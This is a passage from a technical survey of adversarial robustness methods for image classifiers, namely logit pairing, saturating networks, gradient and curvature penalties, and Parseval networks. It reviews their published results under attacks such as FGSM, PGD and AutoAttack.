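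Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 reduced accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps and the same epsilon, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network chose the attacker's target class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks, so the comparison with 27.9% is not exact.

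Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that pairing sometimes lowered the loss near the image and made the loss surface bumpier. PGD then needed more steps, but it still found an adversarial example. They also pointed out that the released method applied the classification loss to clean images and generated adversarial examples aimed at a chosen wrong class. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst perturbation it can find.

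Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined all three penalties on several datasets in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. Nobody had released squeezing or clean-pairing networks, so they trained their own with Gaussian noise. They then searched for better PGD step sizes and repeated the attack from many random starting points. On MNIST, they set epsilon to 0.3 and ran the attack for 40 steps, then 200, then 200 steps from each of 10,000 starting points. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, they set epsilon to 16/255 and ran the attack for 10 steps, then 400, then 400 steps from each of 100 starting points.

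| Dataset and training method | Standard PGD | Longer PGD | Longer PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
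| Tiny ImageNet, logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean pairing | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appeared more robust than adversarial training under standard PGD, but it lost almost all of its accuracy when PGD was run from many starting points. This test used different network settings and twice the epsilon that Shafahi and colleagues used, so it does not directly refute their 50% figure, but it shows that such a figure can fall sharply under a stronger attack.

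The loss surfaces show why PGD needs restarts. Mosbach and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on individual MNIST images and recorded the final loss each time. A loss above 2.3 guarantees that the attack has succeeded, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the nine others must have a higher one. For some images, only a few starts exceeded that loss. SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at nearby points, also struggled from a single start, leaving the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy. Random search did better than SPSA, and *Square Attack* (2019) reports that its version, with up to 20,000 queries per image, was competitive with many-restart PGD on the squeezing and clean-pairing networks.

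Adversarial logit pairing kept some robustness under the strongest attack. When Mosbach and colleagues added it to a classification loss on clean images, accuracy under that attack was 88.9% on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than with adversarial training. The penalty uses adversarial examples that the attacker's algorithm generates during training, so this method is a variant of adversarial training. Its benefit was inconsistent. Combined with full adversarial training, pairing lowered accuracy on MNIST from 88.0% to 85.7%, and on Tiny ImageNet it raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.2 points. The accuracy of a pretrained Tiny ImageNet network from Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues could not rule out that even the remaining gains came from a distorted loss surface.

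### Saturating networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, flattened every layer instead of only the output. They took their inspiration from the branches of biological neurons, which often respond like switches and so limit how many small inputs can add up. An artificial unit behaves like a switch when its activation function is saturated, meaning that its slope is zero or close to it. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, is nearly flat when $h$ is a large positive or negative number, and the ReLU is flat below zero. Nayebi and Ganguli added the penalty

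$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \phi_c(h_i^l),$$

where $h_i^l$ is the input to unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $\phi_c$ is small in the flat parts of the activation function. They used $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$, the slope, for sigmoids, and $\max(0,h)$ for ReLUs. Training started with $\lambda = 0$ and raised it gradually.

On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.25, a saturated sigmoid network kept 94.43% accuracy under FGSM, compared with zero for an ordinary network and 81.71% for one trained on FGSM examples. A saturated convolutional network kept 98.45%. Iterative attacks also had limited success, and for some pairs of digits, such as a 3 that the attacker wanted labelled as a 7, even 30 million steps of gradient descent failed.

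Nayebi and Ganguli also gradually blended images of one digit into images of another and tracked the output. In the saturated network, the output barely changed for long stretches and then switched abruptly. They took the flat stretches as a likely source of robustness, but a step function is also flat on both sides of its jump, even when the jump is very close to the input.

The next month, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, reproduced the method and looked at the gradients. More than 98% of the entries were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. The remaining entries were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network and may have been rounding errors.

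They fixed this by making the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient, then tested the perturbed image on the original network. Suppose a unit has an input of 100. A computer using 32-bit numbers stores $\sigma(100)$ as exactly 1, so it computes the slope $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ as zero. If the attacker multiplies the input by 0.05, the unit's output is $\sigma(5) = 0.993$, which is almost the same, but the slope with respect to the original input is now about 0.0003, which is large enough for the attacker to use. In the ReLU network the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the output layer instead.

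| Saturated network | Clean images | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with repaired gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Ordinary networks kept 2.5% (sigmoid) and 0.2% (ReLU) accuracy under plain FGSM, so saturation did not protect the sigmoid network. The saturated ReLU network kept slightly more accuracy than the ordinary one, but this is weak evidence of protection because FGSM is a one-step attack. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and could not be certain that the same attack would work on the original networks. They also did not test a convolutional network.

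Saturating networks thus fail in the same way as defensive distillation. The gradient is too small for the computer to store, and a single rescaling restores it. Label smoothing and logit squeezing keep the logits small, so the gradient is available, but following it often fails to reach an adversarial example. The attacker then needs more starting points, larger steps or examples from another network. In both cases, training reduced a quantity that can shrink while the decision boundary stays close to the data.

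### Smoothed labels in adversarial training

More recent work uses softened labels mainly to supplement adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that suitably softened labels, such as those from a teacher network, raise the best robustness that adversarial training reaches. They also reduce robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as training continues. It adds that nobody has a unified explanation for these benefits.

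The best amount of smoothing differs between images. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) compares equal smoothing of 0.2 for every class with 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. Average robustness was similar, but the least robust class was significantly more robust with unequal smoothing. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) works with individual images and instead recommends more smoothing for harder ones. It finds uniform smoothing inadequate for hard training images, which can make adversarial training less effective. The two recommendations may be compatible, since a hard class can contain many easy images.

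Too much smoothing can bring gradient masking back. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) demonstrates this with a deliberately flawed method that combines FGSM training, large random starting perturbations and label smoothing. The resulting network appears highly robust because the attack fails. The paper also cites Pang and colleagues' finding that moderate smoothing improves robustness but excessive smoothing reduces it. *DeepTrust* (2025) found a similar pattern in Android malware detectors trained on labels that mixed the true class with another model's predictions. The detectors became harder to evade when those predictions had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, but easier when the weight was high.

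## Penalties on input gradients and curvature

Softer labels and smaller logits affect a network's slope only indirectly. A more direct approach measures the slope at each training image and adds it to the loss.

### Double backpropagation

The idea is older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun proposed it in 1992 under the name double backpropagation, hoping that a less sensitive network would do better on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence. With the cross-entropy loss, the network minimises

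$$\sum_n \Big[\mathrm{loss}(x_n) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x\, \mathrm{loss}(x_n)\|_2^2\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary training differentiates the loss once, with respect to the weights. This objective already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, so training has to differentiate a second time to learn how the weights affect it. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments this slightly more than doubled the time per batch, while adversarial training with FGSM roughly tripled it.

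By the chain rule, the input gradient is $J^\top(p-y)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits, $p$ is the list of probabilities and $y$ is the label. A network can therefore shrink the gradient by making $J$ small, which is the purpose of the penalty, or by making $p$ almost equal to $y$. The second method is the saturation that made defensive distillation look robust, and it works only on images that the network classifies correctly. On a misclassified image, $p-y$ stays large and bigger logits also make $J$ bigger, so the penalty rises. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this pattern in distilled networks, whose gradients vanished on most images but were so large on the others that the average gradient was the largest of all the networks compared. Networks trained with the penalty kept small but nonzero probabilities for the other classes, and their gradients did not vanish.

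A Jacobian penalty uses the squared entries of $J$ itself, without the factor $p-y$, so saturating the softmax does not reduce it. Shrinking all the logits still reduces the penalty, but the cross-entropy loss discourages this because small logits give uncertain predictions.

### The first tests as a defence

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, turned to a Jacobian penalty after another defence failed. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, to clean up adversarial digits before classification, and it corrected at least 90% of the errors. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network, the attack needed only 40 to 60% as much distortion as it did against the classifier alone. They concluded that smoothness has to be trained into the whole network at once.

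The Jacobian of the whole network was too expensive for them to penalise, so their deep contractive network penalises each layer's Jacobian separately:

$$\mathrm{loss} + \sum_j \lambda_j \left\|\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\right\|,$$

where $h_j$ is the output of layer $j$. On MNIST the average distortion of an adversarial example rose from 0.084 to 0.107 in the best case, and from 0.095 to 0.106 for a convolutional network. The attack still succeeded on every image. On one of the networks, adding Gaussian noise to every layer during training raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, nearly as much as the penalty's 0.102. The gain was thus small, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) points out that the evidence for it came from attacks based on L-BFGS, which later attacks surpassed.

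Ross and Doshi-Velez tested their penalised networks on MNIST and two similar datasets, one of house numbers and one of printed letters. The networks resisted FGSM examples made on other networks, and at large perturbation sizes they generally did better than adversarially trained ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", which use the attacked network's own gradients. The tests also included a targeted version of FGSM and the saliency-map attack, but not the Carlini–Wagner attack or PGD with many restarts.

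One result suggests that the decision boundary had moved. Eleven people were shown MNIST digits that the saliency-map attack had altered until the network chose a target class. They judged the target to be the most plausible label for 16.4% of the digits that fooled the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network and none for a distilled one. Fooling the penalised network therefore sometimes required turning the image into a different digit. However, the study was small, and the penalised and ordinary networks were much closer on the house numbers, at 46.3% and 40.0%.

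### The link to robustness

Why should a small gradient help at all? Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from the linear approximation of the loss. If $g$ is the input gradient, a small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_j \delta_j g_j$. Under an L-infinity limit, each $\delta_j$ can be at most epsilon in either direction, so

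$$\sum_j \delta_j g_j \ \le\ \epsilon \sum_j |g_j| = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

The two sides are equal when every $\delta_j$ is $\epsilon$ times the sign of $g_j$, which is the FGSM perturbation. Under an L2 limit, the worst perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$ to first order. In general, the worst first-order rise is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the L1 norm for L-infinity attacks and the L2 norm for L2 attacks.

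Suppose the gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image have an average size of 0.01. With 3,072 entries, the gradient's L1 norm is about 31, and a perturbation with an epsilon of 8/255 can raise the loss by about 0.96. If the correct class had a probability of 0.9, that increase would lower it to about 0.34.

The same approximation connects the penalty to adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM examples. To first order, this average equals the clean loss plus $\frac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_1$, so for small enough $\epsilon$, training on FGSM examples is equivalent to penalising the L1 norm of the gradient.

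Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also proved that for most common network designs, $\|g\|_1$ at initialisation grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A standard ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the first-order damage from the same epsilon starts out about seven times as large. In their experiments, this dependence on input size persisted after training and faded only under strong regularisation.

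### When the surface is curved

All of this assumes that the loss is nearly linear as far out as epsilon. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, add the next term. Along a single direction,

$$\mathrm{loss}(x+r) \approx \mathrm{loss}(x) + g\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu r^2,$$

where $\nu$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss can rise before the predicted class changes. Solving for the distance at which that happens gives

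$$r^* = \frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right).$$

Take $c = 0.6$ and compare a gradient of 1 with one that a penalty has cut to 0.1:

| Curvature | Distance to the boundary, gradient 1 | Distance to the boundary, gradient 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.109 |

On a flat surface, the penalty moves the boundary ten times as far away. With a curvature of 100, the same penalty moves it only 9% farther, but a researcher who looked only at gradients would still report a tenfold improvement. FGSM would overestimate the improvement in the same way because it relies on the gradient at the image.

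With many inputs, the curvature is given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The formula then becomes a lower bound on the distance, where $\nu$ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and $g$ is the length of the gradient. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In a CIFAR-10 network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had fine-tuned on adversarial examples, the cosine between these directions averaged 0.90, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

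### CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that adversarial training sharply lowers the curvature of the loss around test images. To find out whether that was a cause of robustness or a by-product, they lowered the curvature directly. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\|\nabla \mathrm{loss}(x+hz) - \nabla \mathrm{loss}(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is a vector of length 1 along the sign of the gradient and $h$ is a fixed step. The penalty compares two gradients a finite distance apart. This matters for ReLU networks, which consist of flat pieces joined at creases. Exactly at a point the logits have no curvature, however sharply they bend a little farther on. CURE does not penalise the gradient itself.

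Twenty epochs of fine-tuning with CURE raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to 36.3%, with epsilon at 8/255. Adversarial training reached 43.7%. On a larger network, CURE reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. Each CURE update needs two backward passes, while training with a strong attack needs about ten.

The checks found no sign of gradient masking. On the larger network, 100 steps of PGD left 41.1% accuracy, only slightly less than 20 steps did. The gradient-free attack SPSA was weaker than PGD, leaving 44.5%, as expected when gradients are not masked.

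Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, whereas here a more linear loss made a network more robust. The two findings are compatible because a linear function is easy to attack when it is steep. When the loss is nearly linear, its gradient accurately predicts how much an attack can raise it, and training can lower the loss on perturbed images only by making the slope shallow.

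### Local linearity regularisation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, replaced the fixed step with a search. They measure how far the loss departs from its linear approximation anywhere within epsilon:

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big|\mathrm{loss}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{loss}(x)-\delta^\top\nabla \mathrm{loss}(x)\big|.$$

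Adding and subtracting the linear term then gives, for every permitted $\delta$,

$$|\mathrm{loss}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{loss}(x)| \ \le\ |\delta^\top\nabla \mathrm{loss}(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon,x).$$

Unlike the first-order formula, this bound holds at any distance up to $\epsilon$. Training can only estimate $\gamma$ by gradient steps, which may miss the true maximum, so the bound is not a certificate. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) searches for the $\delta$ with the largest departure from linearity and penalises both terms on the right at that point.

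The first term may even be unnecessary. For the cross-entropy loss, Qin and colleagues derive that

$$|\delta^\top\nabla \mathrm{loss}(x)| \ \le\ \sqrt{2\gamma/p_y},$$

apart from an approximation error, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $p_y = 0.9$, the linear part can change the loss by at most 0.47. A cross-entropy loss cannot be both steep and straight, so straightening it also makes it shallower. In practice they kept the gradient term because it helped on some datasets, above all ImageNet.

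Like adversarial training, LLR uses a search, but it needs far fewer steps. A network can defeat a short attack by bending its loss surface, but this raises the LLR penalty. When Qin and colleagues ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with one or two PGD steps, $\gamma$ was around 10 and accuracy under their strongest attack was zero. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy rose to 46%. A network trained with two search steps on $\gamma$ alone reached 44.5%.

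The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results with epsilon at 8/255. All four networks have the same architecture and use softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. The multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class in turn and maximises a difference of logits.

| Training method | Clean images | Weak 20-step attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
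| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the weak attack but loses eight points under the strong one, while CURE and LLR lose about three. Qin and colleagues suspect some gradient masking in the adversarially trained network. They also tested the published CURE network, which had only 37.57% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack. This is below its original PGD figure by about as much as one would expect from a stronger attack.

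On the first 1,000 ImageNet test images, with epsilon at 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy and adversarial training kept 39.7%. LLR trained in 7 hours and adversarial training in 36 on the same hardware. LLR's accuracy advantage disappeared at 16/255, where both kept about 6% and LLR had lost far more accuracy on clean images. Linearity is harder to maintain over a larger region. Perturbations of that size were plainly visible.

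### Smooth activations and the return of the plain gradient penalty

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports results competitive with adversarial training from a penalty on the gradient alone, although controlling curvature had seemed necessary by then. The method estimates the size of the gradient from differences in the loss between nearby points, which avoids the second differentiation. Training ImageNet networks this way took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. The paper also describes the earlier evidence for gradient penalties as mixed.

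Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, made the strongest case. They fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, a modern image network with smooth activations, on unperturbed ImageNet pictures with a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. For comparison, they ran a leading adversarial training recipe from the same starting point. Accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows:

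| Training | Clean images | Epsilon 1/255 | Epsilon 2/255 | Epsilon 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the penalty took 63% as long per batch as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and epsilon at 8/255, it reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training.

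To explain why earlier attempts had done worse, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a 50-layer ResNet with the smooth functions GeLU and SiLU, and trained each version both ways. The robust accuracy figures are again for AutoAttack at epsilon = 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
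| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

A smooth activation adds one or two points to adversarial training and more than 23 to the gradient penalty. The difference arises because training with the penalty differentiates the network twice. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the weights almost never switches it. The input gradient depends heavily on which units are on and jumps when one switches, but the derivative of the penalty leaves out these jumps, so gradient descent does not account for them. A GeLU's slope changes gradually, so the derivative includes the effect of that change.

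Even smooth networks collapsed unless training used an adaptive method such as Adam with a low initial learning rate, because the size of the gradient changes drastically at first. The training method may therefore explain some of the earlier failures.

Smoothness plays a smaller role in the other methods. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) recommends smooth activations for adversarial training and reports a record on ImageNet, though with a large network. In Qin and colleagues' comparison on a deeper CIFAR-10 network, softplus raised the accuracy of adversarial training under the multi-targeted attack from 46.89% to 49.79% but barely changed that of TRADES. Their own CURE network, which used softplus, scored eight points higher than the published one, but they credit most of such gains to a better learning-rate schedule.

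### Robustness or masking?

Papernot and colleagues object that smoothing a network only near its training images is a form of masking. This objection applies to gradient penalties more than to any other method, because they minimise the gradients that an attacker needs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their networks had much smaller gradients on training images than on test images, so even the first-order benefit may not carry over fully to new data.

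The ImageNet results hold up well against the first objection. The gradient-penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy on PGD examples made on the adversarially trained network, but 54% on PGD examples made with its own gradients, so its own gradients still gave the stronger attack. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 points, and accuracy fell smoothly to zero as epsilon grew. However, the paper does not describe an adaptive attack on this defence.

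The penalised network was also smooth over a wider region than the penalty required. At clean images, it had almost the same gradients and curvature as the adversarially trained network, and the curvature relative to the gradient was more than a thousand times lower than after ordinary training, although the objective had no curvature term. Farther out along the direction of an attack, the penalised network's slope and curvature climb faster than the adversarially trained network's, which is consistent with its growing deficit at larger epsilon. The objection is therefore partly right, because the protection weakens with distance, but it weakens slowly enough to be useful at 4/255.

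To first order, FGSM training minimises the same objective as the gradient penalty. In the same Swin experiments, however, it collapsed partway through training, and a network that kept 52% accuracy under FGSM kept only 9.78% under PGD. A network could in principle also satisfy a penalty at the image itself without becoming robust, if its loss were flat there but rose steeply just beyond. This did not happen with the Swin network, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute to the bias of modern architectures towards smooth functions. That explanation is plausible, but it means that the robustness depends on the architecture as well as the penalty.

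A network can satisfy a gradient penalty without becoming robust. In robust networks, input gradients are concentrated on the edges of objects, so researchers tried training networks to have this property, with no penalty on the gradient's size. When they aligned the gradient of a class's logit with the edges, accuracy under AutoAttack reached 35.02%. When they used the absolute value of the gradient instead, training succeeded but the network did not become robust. Its gradients had the right size in the right places, but their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel.

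The penalties that survived strong attacks thus share two features: training could reduce the penalised quantity, which for a plain gradient penalty requires smooth activations, and the loss stayed nearly linear over most of the distance available to the attacker. CURE and LLR enforce the second condition by evaluating the network at points away from the image, while the Swin network met it without a term that enforced it. Deep contractive networks had neither feature, and they penalised each layer without regard to how the layers combine. None of these methods controls the slope at every input, so none of them yields a certified radius.

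## Parseval networks

In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) tried to limit a network's slope at every input instead of only near the training images. Their method constrains the weights, which are the same for every input, so that no hidden layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested keeping each layer's spectral norm small, but had not tested the idea or worked out how to handle convolutions.

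### From the Lipschitz constant to the adversarial loss

Suppose an attacker moves an image by at most $\epsilon$. If the network has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, its logits move by at most $\Lambda\epsilon$. If the loss, as a function of the logits, has Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, it rises by at most $\lambda\Lambda\epsilon$. This holds for every permitted change, including the worst one, so averaging over all images gives

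$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{loss}(x+\delta)\Big] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{loss}(x)\big] + \lambda\Lambda\epsilon.$$

For the cross-entropy loss, $\lambda$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$ in the L2 norm. The gradient with respect to the logits, $p-y$, is longest when the network gives all the probability to one wrong class, which makes one entry 1, another −1 and the rest 0.

If $\Lambda = 1$ and the L2 epsilon is 0.141, the loss on any image can rise by at most 0.2. A loss that starts below 0.49 therefore stays below 0.69, which is about $\log 2$, so the correct class keeps more than half of the probability and the prediction cannot change. With $\Lambda = 100$, the loss could rise by as much as 20, so the bound cannot guarantee any prediction.

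Cisse and colleagues also cite a theorem that bounds the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. This bound grows with $\Lambda$, so a small constant might improve ordinary accuracy as well as robustness.

### Constraining each layer

Parseval training keeps the rows of each hidden weight matrix $W$ nearly orthonormal, so each row has length close to 1, any two rows are nearly perpendicular, and $WW^\top \approx I$. (The paper writes the product in the other order, which does not fit the dimensions it gives.) A matrix with exactly orthonormal rows is called a Parseval tight frame. All its singular values are 1, so it never lengthens a vector.

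Fixing the lengths of the rows would not be enough. If a layer has 100 identical rows of length 1, an input that points along them comes out ten times as long, because each of the 100 output entries equals the input's length. Weight normalisation, an existing technique that controls row lengths, therefore does not stop the spectral norm from growing.

A convolution applies one small matrix to many overlapping patches of its input. With a one-dimensional filter of width $2k+1$, each input value appears in up to $2k+1$ patches, so the squared lengths of the patches add up to at most $2k+1$ times the squared length of the input. Cisse and colleagues compensate by multiplying the layer's output by $(2k+1)^{-1/2}$. For a 3-by-3 image filter, a pixel appears in up to nine patches, so the same reasoning gives a factor of 1/3.

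Residual networks need another change. Each of their blocks adds its input $x$ to a processed version $f(x)$. When both parts have Lipschitz constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, and a chain of twelve blocks can reach 4,096. A Parseval network replaces the sum with a weighted average,

$$\alpha\,x + (1-\alpha)\,f(x), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

whose constant is at most 1. Training learns the two weights like any others, then moves them to the nearest pair that is non-negative and sums to 1. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4.

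These rules apply to the hidden layers. For the final layer, Cisse and colleagues use ordinary weight decay, which discourages large weights but does not cap their size.

### The orthogonality update

Keeping the rows exactly orthonormal would take too much computation, so Cisse and colleagues settle for an approximation. They start from a penalty on the distance between $WW^\top$ and the identity matrix:

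$$R(W) = \frac{b}{4}\,\|WW^\top - I\|^2,$$

where the norm adds up the squared entries and $b$ sets the strength. The gradient is $b\,(WW^\top - I)W$. (The paper has $b/2$ in the penalty and omits a factor of 2 from the gradient, which leads to the same update.) After every ordinary training step, they take one gradient step on this penalty:

$$W \ \leftarrow\ W - b\,(WW^\top - I)W \ =\ (1+b)\,W - b\,WW^\top W.$$

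The singular value decomposition shows what the update does. Write $W = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. Since $U^\top U$ and $V^\top V$ are identity matrices, $WW^\top W = US^3V^\top$, and the new matrix is

$$U\big[(1+b)\,S - b\,S^3\big]V^\top.$$

The update therefore leaves $U$ and $V$ alone and moves each singular value $s$ to

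$$s\,(1 + b - b\,s^2).$$

The update leaves a singular value of 1 unchanged, raises smaller ones, and lowers moderately larger ones. With $b = 1/2$, a singular value of 0.5 becomes $0.5 \times (1.5 - 0.125) = 0.688$, then 0.869, then 0.975. Such a large $b$ works only if the matrix starts at a reasonable scale, because a singular value above about 2.24 would grow with every update.

Cisse and colleagues used validation data to choose $b = 0.0003$ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With this value, one update moves a singular value of 0.5 to 0.50011. Reaching 0.975 takes about 6,800 updates, or 17 of the 200 passes through the training images. The constraint has time to take effect, but the gradient of the loss also changes the weights at every step. If that gradient raised a singular value by 0.0003 each time, the two effects would balance when the singular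 value was about 1.32.

In practice, Cisse and colleagues found that the singular values clustered tightly around 1 in two layers of a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, even though each update used only a random 30% of the rows to save computation. They report similar results for convolutional networks. Ordinary training produced a much wider spread.

### Results against FGSM

The main experiments used wide residual networks, with 28 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 16 layers for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The plain networks used for comparison had weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs.

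Cisse and colleagues attacked all of these networks with FGSM and measured the perturbation by its signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

$$20\,\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

At 40 dB, the change is $10^{-40/20} = 1\%$ of the image's length. FGSM changes every value by the same amount, so if the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, each one moves by 0.005, or 1.3 of its 255 steps. At 33 dB, the change is 2.2% of the image's length, and each value moves by about 2.9 steps. Both shifts are well below the 8-step limit common in CIFAR-10 tests.

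| Network | Clean images | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Plain | 95.63% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| Orthogonality only | 95.82% | 78.79% | 61.38% |
| Full Parseval | 96.28% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| Plain, adversarially trained | 95.49% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| Orthogonality only, adversarially trained | 95.59% | 87.02% | 85.23% |
| Full Parseval, adversarially trained | 96.08% | 86.89% | 84.53% |
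| **CIFAR-100** | | | |
| Plain | 79.70% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| Orthogonality only | 81.07% | 49.97% | 32.99% |
| Full Parseval | 80.72% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| Plain, adversarially trained | 79.23% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| Orthogonality only, adversarially trained | 80.34% | 53.21% | 52.60% |
| Full Parseval, adversarially trained | 80.19% | 58.86% | 39.56% |

The best result is on CIFAR-100 at 40 dB, where the full method kept 55.41% accuracy, compared with 44.62% for the plain network. On CIFAR-10 at 33 dB, the gain was less than two points. The network with only the orthogonality constraint did worse than the unconstrained one at 33 dB on both datasets, so the weighted averages in the residual blocks seem to matter at least as much as the orthonormal rows that give the method its name. On SVHN, the full method gained less than one point at 40 dB and lost a quarter of a point on clean images.

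At 33 dB, adversarial training helped much more than Parseval constraints. Cisse and colleagues replaced half of each batch with FGSM examples, which raised the plain CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 67.21% to 84.87%. Adding Parseval constraints to adversarial training made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the full method reduced accuracy from 51.78% to 39.56%. These results contradict their conclusion that the combination works well against larger perturbations. The high accuracies are also doubtful, since training on FGSM examples can mask gradients.

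Cisse and colleagues also tested fully connected networks with four hidden layers. Parseval training beat weight decay on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They again used FGSM as the only attack.

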